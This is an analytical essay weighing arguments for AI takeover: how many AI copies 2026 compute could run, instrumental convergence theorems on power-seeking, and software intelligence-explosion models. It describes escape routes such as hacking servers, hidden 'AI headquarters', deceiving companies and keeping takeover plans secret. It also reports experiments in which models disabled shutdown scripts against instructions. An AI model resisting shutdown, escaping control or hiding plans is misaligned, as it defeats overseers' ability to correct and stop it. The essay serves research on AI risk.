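Training runs so far have used far less than 10³⁰ FLOP. In December 2026, Anthropic published data on its models' training in Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The LessWrong user backslashN writes in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the company disclosed that its leading models mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including the later stages of training. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

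Karnofsky's estimate of the compute needed to run one copy has held up better. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guesses that some of Anthropic's Opus models use about 450 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) for each token, or fragment of a word. Each parameter takes about two operations per token, so a copy writing 100 tokens per second would need about 9 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, which is almost exactly Karnofsky's figure.

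If each copy needs 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the compute used to train a typical 2026 Claude model could run about 32,000 copies for a year, one ten-thousandth of Karnofsky's estimate.

AI companies now have far more hardware than one training run needs, so training compute doesn't reliably indicate how many copies could run. The world's AI chips have passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s, a standard Nvidia chip, according to January 2026 Epoch AI data reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the chips ran at 40% of that capacity and each copy needed 10¹⁴ operations per second, they could run about 60 million copies at once.

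| Source of computing power | FLOP in a year | Copies running for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's training run, about 2036 | 10³⁰ | 317 million |
| Upper figure for most Claude models of 2026 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
| Grok 4's training run | 5 × 10²⁶ | 160,000 |
| All AI chips installed by January 2026, at 40% use | 1.9 × 10²⁹ | 60 million |

The bottom row brings back a population on Karnofsky's scale, but only if the AI runs on every AI chip in the world. Whereas in Karnofsky's version whoever trains the first human-level AI can run the copies, here the chips belong to thousands of companies and several rival governments. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* notes that much of the world's supply is outside the top laboratories, although OpenAI and Anthropic may come to use more of it.

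The supply of AI agents is growing fast. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) start from the memory chips that manufacturers are expected to ship from 2025 through 2027, since memory limits how many AI chips can be made. They estimate that this hardware could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's best models, counting each continuously running session as one agent. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the range as 33 to 171 million. Because agents don't sleep or take weekends off, they could work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. On a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents. The comparison with employees is based on hours, and Li and Bye warn that the quality of the work varies and that slow data center construction could delay the hardware.

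In November 2026, Li estimated that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in one year (*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). Raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold over the same period, so much of the increase came from chips that run agents more efficiently. If a human-level system needed ten times as much computing per copy as today's models, about 18 months of growth at the 4.6-fold annual rate would make up the difference.

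Copies can also work faster than people. In an essay quoted in *Counting AGIs*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects millions of copies working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027, a leading company will use 6% of its computing power to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed, giving them as much thinking time as 50 million people.

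All these counts are very rough. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* gives two estimates for OpenAI alone. Dividing the company's computing power by an estimate of the human brain's gives about 100,000 workers, and Epoch's own method gives about 500 times as many. Still, tens of millions of copies is a reasonable guess for the late 2020s if someone builds a human-level system that costs about as much to run as today's models.

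### Why numbers can't replace ability

A population of AIs can do jobs that no single member could. Grace's comparison with the Manhattan Project therefore applies much less to all of a developer's AIs together than to a single one. According to Epoch AI, Amazon and Anthropic's New Carlisle data center has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. Under the assumptions above, that is enough to run nearly 3 million copies.

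But if one copy lacks a skill, they all do, so any part of a takeover that needs that skill remains a bottleneck however many copies there are. The copies also tend to make the same mistakes. When GPT-6 Astra mistook its own failed test runs for a finding, a second copy checking the work might well have agreed with it. Identical copies are much worse at correcting each other's errors than a group of different people.

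So Karnofsky's argument still requires AIs with at least human-level ability, and it also requires enough of them. The ability he needs may be a little higher than his definition implies. He writes that each AI might be as skilled as unusually well-paid people such as scientists, software engineers and financial traders. A million average office workers would struggle to get rich on the stock market, particularly if other traders were also using AI.

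It's unclear how many copies would be enough to take over. Karnofsky's standard is a population similar in size to humanity's, or larger. The 60 million copies that the world's chips could have run in January 2026 are about 1% of the working-age population. Even counting their longer hours, they would equal only roughly 250 million full-time workers. Their speed, and any robots and weapons people had already given them, could narrow the gap. But a population of this size would have to be much better organized than the people opposing it.

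### Coordination and shared aims

Large groups of people have trouble acting together because their members want different things and don't trust one another. Copies of one model might largely avoid this, since they have the same training and can predict one another well. Karnofsky thinks AIs would have many ways to communicate, such as opening email accounts.

It is harder to explain why the AIs would *want* to cooperate. When a reader asked Karnofsky about this, he said there was no clear answer, but he thought it reasonably likely that AIs developed by very similar processes would share many goals or find it easier to cooperate with each other than with people. That is plausible for copies of one model, but even identical copies can have conflicting aims. If each copy wants to finish its own assignment, then a copy helping a company win a contract and a copy helping that company's competitor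 have opposite goals, despite having the same training. A shared goal has to be about the world, such as putting AIs in charge, rather than about each copy's own assignment, and each copy has to care about it enough to risk being shut down.

The main objection to this scenario is that many companies and governments will have AI, and their systems will keep one another in check. Karnofsky thinks this is a reasonable response to many horror stories about new technology. But he replies that it doesn't help if AIs collectively have different goals from humans and are willing to coordinate against humans, because the danger then depends on the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans.

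This reply assumes the point in dispute. If half the AIs remained loyal to their owners, people would have tens of millions of tireless allies, and comparing the number of AIs with the number of humans would no longer show which side was stronger. But having several AI companies doesn't guarantee such a split. Companies that use similar methods could all make the same mistake about their AIs' goals, and many customers could be running the same model. How much protection rival AIs offer therefore depends on how different they are, and on whether the loyal ones have enough computing power and access to make a difference.

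More copies raise an attempt's chance of success, but they don't show that the AIs would prefer takeover to their best peaceful alternative.

### Resources safe from shutdown

People could shut down hostile AIs by switching off the servers they run on, and Karnofsky concedes that this would be an obstacle for them. The AIs would need what he calls an "AI headquarters", meaning property where they could run servers, do research and eventually build equipment without interference. They might get one with the help of human allies, by deceiving a company about what its own servers were doing, or under a government's protection. Once the headquarters was strong enough, people might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

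He thinks that a modest amount of property could house a huge population, possibly underground. The 2026 figures make that look difficult. On the assumptions above, a million copies would need roughly 400 megawatts, more than a third of New Carlisle's power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts. Nobody could hide a facility that size in a basement, though someone might pass it off as an ordinary business. Cheaper models would need less power, but they are also less capable. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. The US government could therefore order most of it switched off, if it acted in time.

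Karnofsky thinks restricting human-level AI to a small share of the world's computers could be even more dangerous. A single escaped AI could break into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruit some human allies, and earn money to rent more servers, with little competition for them. In this scenario, the AI first needs to be good at finding security holes, and the large population comes later.

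That ability has arrived early. Bogaart and colleagues report that in Epoch's offline tests, the freely downloadable model GLM 5.3 broke into six recent versions of Firefox without human help, for about $1,000 each. The researchers couldn't repeat this with Chrome. Breaking into a browser is also much easier than keeping control of thousands of expensive chips whose owners will notice that their own work has stopped. Polls in June and September 2026 found no detectable rise in the share of US adults reporting cyber incidents, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

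The AIs also depend on physical supply chains. Chips wear out, power stations need fuel and repairs, and human-level AI as defined here does only the work people do at computers. Karnofsky replies that AIs could pay or persuade people to act for them and operate robots remotely. He also expects businesses and armies to have put AIs in charge of many machines already. People might lose power that way without any attack, but that is a different argument. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, point out that robots have to be built, whereas software can be copied. Producing a hundred million robots takes factories, motors and years, while running a hundred million more copies of an AI might take only a software command and enough chips.

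AIs that attacked before they had enough robots would have to keep millions of people working in mines, factories and power stations, by force or deception. Karnofsky's definition of defeat includes enslavement, so he can allow for this. But the AIs would then have to govern a hostile population as well as beat it, and he says much less about how they would govern it.

### Long plans and human response

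A takeover requires many steps, and failing at one can ruin the rest. A plan with 20 independent steps that must all succeed works only 36% of the time if each step has a 95% chance of success, and 82% of the time if each has a 99% chance. Karnofsky doesn't directly address this objection, but he describes several routes that the AIs could combine and says his worry doesn't depend on any particular one. Having alternatives helps when a failure goes unnoticed and the AIs can try again, but it helps less when a failure reveals what they are doing.

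A larger population of AIs makes a takeover plan harder to keep secret. Suppose 300 million copies know of a plan, and each has a one-in-100-million chance per year of giving it away. If those chances are independent, the plan has only about a 5% chance of staying secret for a year. The AIs could improve their odds by keeping most copies unaware of the plan until the last moment. They might also need no explicit plan, if each copy would join a revolt once it saw one succeeding. Identical copies may also behave alike, so the chances may not be independent, and the true odds of secrecy could be much higher or lower than 5%.

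Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that people would respond in time. In his main scenario, the AIs mostly behave well while they wait for an opportunity, and the occasional incident doesn't persuade the world to stop using AI. He compares this to civil wars and revolutions, in which people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win together.

Humans might also unite quickly once they saw the danger, and nearly all of them would have the same interest in stopping it, which is seldom true in a civil war. But by then, switching off the AIs could shut down much of the economy. Governments would hesitate if the evidence was ambiguous, and Karnofsky expects the full scale of the threat to stay ambiguous for a long time. His case is therefore stronger in a world that already relies on human-level AI for most office work than in the first months after someone builds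 it.

### How the argument fares at each level

The argument as stated fails for economically transformative AI. Tens of millions of copies could exist within a few years, but people would still do some necessary tasks better, no matter how many copies there were. But a takeover wouldn't require every office skill, so the danger depends on which skills the AIs lack. Poor judgment in long projects would hinder a takeover much more than poor taste in website design.

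The argument supports the claim that takeover by human-level AIs is possible, but not that it is likely. The AIs would need a population of at least tens of millions, a common aim that most of them would take risks for, hardware that people could not switch off, and control over enough physical work to keep the hardware running. The growth in computing capacity makes a population of that size fairly easy to believe. The common aim is the least certain condition, and Karnofsky openly assumes it. A small group of human-level AIs could still do serious damage, but taking lasting control is much harder.

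Moderately superhuman AI would need fewer copies to take over and would make fewer mistakes in a long plan. A million systems, each somewhat better than the best engineers, negotiators and hackers, would be a more dangerous opponent than Karnofsky's population of ordinary skilled workers. Loyal AIs of similar strength could still stop them, and the hostile systems would still need people or robots for physical work.

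With strongly superhuman AI, a large population is no longer necessary, because a single system could outdo humanity's combined efforts.

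## The claim that almost any goal leads an AI to seek power

Arguments about AI takeover, whether by one AI or by millions, assume that the AIs will want power. The usual reason to expect this is Bostrom's premise of instrumental convergence, that survival and power help with almost any final goal. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee when it's off. If the premise holds, people can predict that an AI will seek power without knowing its final goal.

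### Omohundro's and Bostrom's versions

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that all advanced AI systems are likely to have several "basic drives", by which he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted" (quoted in Bostrom 2012, *The Superintelligent Will*). Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge, which people don't have to file a tax return, even though most have good reason to file one.

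Bostrom lists five things that would help an agent across a wide range of goals and situations: continuing to exist, keeping its present final goals, becoming more intelligent, having better technology, and having more resources. He concludes that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He also gives exceptions. A program that can copy itself has little reason to protect any one copy, and an agent with reliable expert advisers may not need more intelligence of its own.

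Bostrom openly focuses on a superintelligent agent that reasons far better than any human, partly because a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice what would help it. His strongest claim, that an AI would seek unlimited resources, is about a superintelligence with no serious rivals. Once such an AI could build a space probe that copies itself, a single launch would start the colonization of a large part of the universe, so even slightly useful resources would be worth acquiring. Bostrom concedes that gathering more resources may often not be worth the effort for agents that lack such technology or have equally strong competitors. People leave out these conditions about technology and rivals when they shorten the thesis to "almost any goal leads an AI to seek power".

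### Wanting power and wanting enough to disempower humanity

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that often go under the same name:

- *Goal Realization*: power would raise an agent's chance of achieving a wide range of goals.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue power.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they will probably pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently disempowered.

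Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. So Goal Realization can be true of an agent even when Goal Pursuit is false. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is a larger step still, since most people want a salary, but few would commit a robbery to get rich and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a country may seek power without destroying its competitors, because it may care at least a little about the people who live in them.

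The three claims require different levels of capability. Goal Realization requires almost none, because extra money would help even a simple trading program. Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that this claim also needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. The obvious candidate is raising the chance of success. Goal Pursuit requires an AI that makes plans and can see that power would help. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires the condition in Carlsmith's framework, that an attempt at takeover looks better to the AI than its best peaceful alternative. This is far more likely if the AI is strong enough to win easily.

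### A theorem about two rooms and a shutdown

Several researchers have tried to replace the informal argument with a proof. The best-known attempt is *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which models the world as a Markov decision process, a set of states and rules for how actions lead from one state to another. A *reward function* gives each state a number. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and an *optimal* policy collects at least as much reward as any other policy.

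In their small example, an agent starts at a junction and makes a choice it can't undo. It can enter the room on the left or the one on the right, or shut down for good. The right-hand room has two spots, and the agent can stay at either for as long as it likes. The left-hand room also has two, but at one of them the agent can't stay put and has to keep leaving and coming back.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

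power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state *s*, R(s) is the reward for being in that state, and γ (between 0 and 1) is the weight the agent gives to reward one step later compared with reward now. Subtracting R(s) removes reward the agent had no influence over, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

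Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down receives the shutdown state's reward, which is 1/2 on average. In the right-hand room, the agent can choose the better of two spots, and the better of two random numbers averages 2/3. In the left-hand room, a very patient agent averages 7/12 because it can occupy one of the spots only every other step.

The proof doesn't depend on these numbers. If a reward function makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a spot in the right-hand room makes going right better than shutting down. Each reward function that favors shutdown can therefore be paired with one that favors going right, so at least as many functions favor going right as favor shutdown. The majority grows when there are more places to go. A patient agent in the example could settle in four places: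 the shutdown state, one spot on the left and two on the right. Shutdown is the best of the four in at most a quarter of the ways to shuffle the rewards.

The same reasoning applies to the video game Pac-Man, in which a player who meets a ghost is stuck on the "game over" screen, while one who stays alive can still reach thousands of other positions. Most reward functions make it best to avoid the ghost, even those that have nothing to do with the game's score.

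Turner and colleagues make an assumption about capability when they use optimal policies to represent "highly intelligent agents". They acknowledge that even superhuman policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments, so an optimal policy for the real world is probably out of reach even for strongly superhuman AI. But a few lines of code can find the optimal policy for an environment with two rooms and a shutdown state, and the theorem applies to that program too. How capable an agent must be for the theorem to apply therefore depends on how complicated its environment is.

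Turner and colleagues also assume that the agent in their model can avoid shutdown. Whether a real AI could stop its owners from switching it off is a separate question that depends on how capable it is. They write that the kind of agent they model would generally prevent deactivation "if physically possible". They only conjecture that such agents would gather resources at everyone else's expense, and they make no claim about when AI might become able to seek power on a large scale.

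### Agents that are not optimal

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the assumption of optimality. They study decision procedures that are *retargetable*, meaning that changing their settings, such as which outcome has the highest value, can redirect them from one set of outcomes to another. Suppose a Pac-Man player can die, get a cherry or get an apple, and values these outcomes at 10, 5 and 0 in some order. In two of the six possible orders, death is worth 10 and the player walks into the ghost. In the other four, the player survives. In general, if someone can turn each setting that leads to death into *n* settings that lead to survival, without producing the same setting twice, then settings that lead to survival are at least *n* times as common. In this example, *n* is 2.

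A perfect optimizer is retargetable in this sense, but so is a procedure that picks one of the three outcomes at random and therefore survives two times out of three. A procedure that always picks death is not retargetable. Picking at random takes no ability, so the theorem's capability threshold is practically zero. But the threshold is this low only because the theorem uses "seeking power" in a very weak sense. Someone wandering blindfolded through a large building with one open window will probably not fall out, but this doesn't show that they are trying to stay inside. A result that covers such behavior can't by itself show that an AI would work hard to gain power or accept risks for it.

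Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable, because useful methods are ones developers can direct at many tasks. If they are right, the tendency to seek power will become stronger as AI improves.

Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár extended the approach to trained agents in 2023. They assumed that training leaves an AI with a goal picked at random from all the goals that fit the rewards it received, and they proved that such an AI would probably avoid shutdown in a situation it hadn't met during training. This setup is closer to how developers make AI. But training isn't equally likely to produce every goal that fits, and some may be much easier to learn than others.

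### Tarsney's random agents

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives a more general treatment. His agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events, and it values the outcome at the end. At each point, it can bring about any of a set of probability distributions over outcomes, called *lotteries*. An agent has more power when this set is larger.

A *random agent* maximizes expected utility, meaning the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities, and its utilities come from a random draw. The draw doesn't favor any outcome over another, doesn't rule out any pattern of utilities, and practically never produces an agent that is indifferent to everything. Three of Tarsney's results matter most here:

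- *Proposition 1.* If one position offers every lottery that another offers and at least one more, a random agent is more likely to choose it, though not certain to.
- *Proposition 2.* If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, a random agent chooses it with probability 1.
- *Proposition 5.* No complete ranking of positions, by power or anything else, correctly predicts which of any two a random agent is more likely to choose.

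Given some idealization, Proposition 1 applies to survival, because an agent that survives can either do nothing, which gives the same result as being destroyed, or do something else. Money and computing power come closer to satisfying Proposition 2, to the extent that they help with any goal. An agent would accept a small enough risk to reach a position that is better in the stronger sense of Proposition 2.

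Neither result applies to most real choices, which open some possibilities and close others. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one of them and gets one of the other nine at random. In the second, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others, which gives that outcome a 25% chance and the others about 8% each. An agent that is happy with anything except one disaster will prefer the first position, where a good outcome is certain instead of about 92% likely. An agent that wants only one of the ten outcomes will prefer the second, where its chance of getting it is 25% instead of about 11%. Nobody can decide which position is more powerful without knowing what the agent wants, and the thesis was supposed to work without that knowledge.

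This difficulty disappears for an agent with *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. The set of lotteries it can choose from contains every other such set, so no agent could do better with less power. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is most predictive for agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. It may predict relatively little in a world where even the strongest agents have many rivals. Tarsney's explicit capability threshold is therefore high. A single AI would have to be strongly superhuman to have such a chance, and weaker AIs would need to act together in very large numbers.

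An agent can also gain power, in Tarsney's sense, without taking any away from others. He imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept whatever toppings anyone suggests. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the pizza. Seeking power leads to conflict when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, and most people picture a misaligned AI and its owners this way.

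### An illustration with numbers

Tarsney leaves open how often random agents would seek power if they might fail. The following example uses invented numbers for illustration and doesn't estimate what any real AI would do.

An agent can accept one fixed outcome or gamble for power. The gamble succeeds with probability *p*, in which case the agent can choose any one of three other outcomes. If the gamble fails, the agent gets a utility of 0. The utility of each of the four outcomes is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

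The agent gambles if *p* times the utility of the best of the three is greater than the utility of the fixed outcome. The best of the three has an average utility of 3/4. The chance that the fixed outcome's utility is below any given number between 0 and 1 equals that number. The share of agents that gamble is therefore 0.75*p*.

| Chance of success (p) | Share that gamble, utilities spread evenly | Share that gamble, most outcomes nearly worthless |
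|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 37.5% | 70% |
| 0.1 | 7.5% | 60% |
| 0.01 | 0.75% | 47% |

With evenly spread utilities, most agents gamble only if the chance of success, *p*, is above two thirds. Offering the winner more options hardly changes this. With 99 outcomes to choose from instead of three, the share that gambles is 0.99*p*, which is still below 10% when *p* is 0.1. Even when success is certain, a quarter of the agents in the table decline because they like the fixed outcome best.

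The right-hand column describes agents that are hard to please. Their utilities are raised to the tenth power, so half of all outcomes are worth less than 0.001 to them. Such an agent probably values the fixed outcome at next to nothing, so it has little to lose by gambling. The share that gamble is 0.75 times the tenth root of *p*, which is almost half even when *p* is one in a hundred. A weak AI with extreme goals may therefore seek power more readily than a much stronger AI with moderate ones. Developers would have to know something about an AI's goals to tell which column is the better guide, and symmetry arguments don't provide that knowledge.

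### Gallow's objection

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants high capability and imagines a superintelligence with random desires. In his model, an outcome includes how it came about, so an agent that wants to calculate digits of π may dislike interrupting its work to take over the world. If the agent's desires are random, and how much it likes one outcome doesn't indicate how much it likes another, then any two available plans are equally likely to be the better one.

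Gallow finds that such an agent leans toward plans that leave less to chance, toward keeping its present desires, and toward choices that give it more choices later. He finds no general bias toward survival, resources or better technology. For example, if an AI's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would delay the delivery. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even the case for keeping one's desires, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require it.

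Wanting more choices also differs from wanting to survive. Suppose an agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same decision again. Roulette leads to more choices, so an agent with random desires is more likely to start by playing it. Gallow adds that a bias may be too small to matter. People asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to name 500,000,000 than 456,034, but are very unlikely to name either.

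The result about pairs of plans doesn't extend to choosing the best of many plans. Suppose 99 out of 100 plans begin with getting rich. Even if any two plans are equally likely to be the better one, the best of all 100 will begin with getting rich about 99% of the time. The bias Gallow finds toward having more choices later comes from this effect. He told readers of a draft that the effect can work against the bias toward leaving less to chance, and that he didn't know which would be stronger.

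His assumption that desires are independent is harder to defend. An AI that wants paperclips will probably value two worlds with equally many paperclips about equally, whether it bought the wire or made it. Under Gallow's assumption, it is just as likely to love one of these worlds and hate the other. That removes most of what people mean by having a goal, and also the reason resources are useful. When readers objected to his assumptions, Gallow asked which probability distribution he should use instead. That is a fair question, and defenders of the thesis need to answer it too.

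Gallow also rejects the reply that power costs less for a superintelligence than for people. He argues that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so assuming low costs means assuming something about the AI's desires. His argument holds for aversions, such as a dislike of deceiving people. But the chance of failure is also a cost, and it falls as an AI becomes more capable, whatever the AI wants. In the illustration, *p* measures ability and the utilities measure desire, and the share of agents that gamble depends on both.

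### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues' theorem doesn't support the conclusion readers draw from it, because it concerns avoiding shutdown, while the argument for catastrophe needs AIs that try to disempower humanity. Resistance to shutdown would help explain why people couldn't stop an AI that was already trying to do that, but it gives no reason to expect an AI to try. Power in the theorem means being well placed to achieve one's goals, so even an AI that wants to save the whales would want power in this sense.

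He also changes the example by replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a huge network of states that the agent can enter but never leave. Inside, the agent can move from any state to any other, and each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it offers more options than either room, so the same theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there.

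Defenders can accept this conclusion, but then the danger is easy to fix by offering every AI a Dreamland. Or they can reply that a sophisticated agent would see that counting 40 sheep is much like counting 41 and would care little about the difference. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply but points out that it gives up the counting argument. If thousands of Dreamland states are worth about as much as a single shutdown state, the number of states an agent can reach doesn't predict what it will do.

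This seems to me too strong a dilemma only for arguments that count states.

Tarsney's Propositions 1 and 2 avoid this problem because they apply only when one position lets an agent do everything the other does, and more. An agent in Dreamland can't do anything outside it, so Dreamland doesn't outrank staying in the world, however many sheep it contains, while absolute power outranks both.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that shuffling an agent's values reveals little about how the agent will behave. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, for example. Someone could list a hundred other crimes he might commit against her, and most ways of shuffling his values would favor one of them, but a longer list doesn't make him more dangerous. His values came from his upbringing and were not chosen at random, and training likewise shapes an AI's goals.

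Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) argue in *Artificial Intelligence* that the question for both sides is whether power would serve the goals that future AIs actually have. Gallow's negative results and the theorems both rely on random desires, so neither settles that question for an AI whose goals come from training.

Thorstad expects training to go fairly well, because more capable systems understand morality and instructions better. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving every living person tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that language models don't take instructions absurdly literally, but weak evidence about a superintelligence, which could understand morality perfectly without caring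 about it, and would have a reason to give the same answer whether or not it cared. So Thorstad's argument also depends on an unstated assumption about capability, and works best for systems too weak to gain from hiding their goals.

### Experiments on existing systems

Some simple AI systems learn to pursue useful things for their own sake. Bales and colleagues describe an AI that researchers trained to collect virtual apples and avoid monsters. It learned to collect shields, which protected it from attack, and kept collecting them in places without monsters, where they were useless. Thorstad discusses another system that learned to open chests with keys but, where keys were plentiful, gathered keys and ignored the chests. In both cases, training had rewarded a means so often that the system pursued it as an end, without working out that resources help with most goals. This can happen at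 a very low level of capability, but it leads an AI to seek whatever was useful in training, which may be worthless elsewhere.

More recent experiments have tested whether language models resist being switched off. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave models simple tasks on a computer and warned them partway through that the machine was about to shut down. Several models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism to finish the tasks, even when instructed not to interfere with it. In some versions of the test, this happened up to 97% of the time.

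The rate depended heavily on how the researchers worded the instructions. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reran an earlier version of the experiment in 2025. When they made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the tasks, the resistance disappeared. The models may have been confused about which instruction mattered more, or training may have rewarded them for getting past obstacles to finishing a task.

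On either explanation, a model well below human level can prevent a shutdown that would keep it from its goal. That is Goal Pursuit on a tiny scale, and it shows that the tendency doesn't require a near-optimal policy. But disabling a script took a single command and had no visible downside, so *p* was close to 1 for these models. The experiments don't show what the models would do if resistance were difficult or likely to fail, and the models gained only the chance to finish a few simple tasks.

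### What the thesis supports at each level

For economically transformative AI, instrumental convergence supports the modest prediction that systems carrying out long tasks will sometimes get around restrictions, keep themselves running or acquire access they don't need, particularly when doing so is easy. Developers have good reason to test for this. The thesis gives little reason to expect such a system to try to take control of the world, because its chance of success would be tiny. An AI with very extreme goals might try anyway, but predicting that would require evidence about its particular goals.

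A human-level AI would have more uses for money, allies and computing power than a weaker one, and would be better at seeing them. But it would also live in a society of people and other AIs about as able as it is, and Bostrom concedes that gathering resources may not be worthwhile in that situation. Most ambitious people in that position pursue ordinary gains, such as a better job. A large population of such AIs would also need a common aim to act together, and instrumental convergence doesn't imply that they would have one, since two AIs that each want power for themselves are rivals.

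The thesis is least informative for moderately superhuman AI. Such a system could gain a great deal of power, but doing so would carry real risk and mean giving up other things it might want. Proposition 5 applies fully to these trade-offs, and a forecast would need specific evidence about the AI's goals.

The thesis comes closest to its popular form when applied to strongly superhuman AI. If an agent could take near-absolute power at little risk, doing so would serve almost any unsatisfied goal about the world, unless the agent also cared about something that taking power would spoil, such as people's freedom to run their own affairs. Whether developers can make an AI care about that freedom, and keep caring once it is strong enough to ignore them, depends on training methods, which theorems about random goals don't address.

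## The claim that AI will quickly improve itself past any threshold

The arguments about takeover by a single AI and about power-seeking are strongest for strongly superhuman AI, which nobody has built. Many authors don't think this weakens the arguments, because they expect an AI that can do its own research to go from human-level to strongly superhuman within months. On that schedule, it hardly matters which level a danger or benefit requires, because AI would reach all the levels at nearly the same time. If it takes 20 years instead, people will live for a long time with systems that are capable enough for only some of these arguments to apply.

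### From Good's machine to a software feedback loop

The British mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an *intelligence explosion*. This idea has become a standard step in the argument that AI could wipe out humanity. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the process that could take an AI with badly specified goals far beyond human intelligence in a relatively short time.

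Good's reasoning shows that improvement could continue, but not that it would be fast. If each machine is 10% better than the last but takes twice as long to design, improvement never stops but keeps getting slower. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and reply that it might not if ideas become harder to find or the process hits a bottleneck. Good's explosion also starts from a machine that is already at least moderately superhuman.

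Recent versions of the claim start from a lower level of capability and focus on software. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, writing for the research organization Forethought in 2025, asked what would happen if AI did all the work of improving AI software while the supply of chips stayed fixed. Making new chips requires factories, but a company can use a better training method on the chips it already has.

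MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make a broader argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year, while they estimate that AI's total cognitive labor is growing more than 500 times as fast. Once AI's total rivals the human total, combined research effort would grow much faster, and they expect a century of technological progress in less than a decade. AI's total grows partly because companies keep buying chips, so the argument could hold even if software improvements alone didn't sustain an explosion. They also specify the level of capability they have in mind, defining AGI as a system that outperforms at least 90% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks.

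### The parameter r

Whether the software loop speeds up or dies away depends mostly on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. *Software efficiency* is how much a developer gets out of a given amount of computing power. If it doubles, the same chips can, in the simplest version of the model, run twice as many equally good AI researchers.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each doubling of cumulative effort takes twice as much new work as the one before, since going from 100 to 200 person-years takes 100 and going from 200 to 400 takes 200. But the workforce is growing too. With *r* = 1, it doubles exactly as fast as the amount of work does, so every doubling takes equally long. With *r* above 1, the workforce outgrows the work and progress accelerates. With *r* below 1, the work outgrows the workforce and progress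 slows. Each doubling of software efficiency takes

2^((1 − r) / r)

times as long as the previous one.

The table assumes that the first doubling after full automation takes two months. That is about four times as fast as a threefold gain per year, a common estimate for recent progress.

| r | The tenth doubling takes | All ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) take |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85 years | 170 years |
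| 0.7 | 2.4 years | 9 years |
| 1 | 2 months | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 3 weeks | 13 months |
| 2 | under 3 days | under 7 months |

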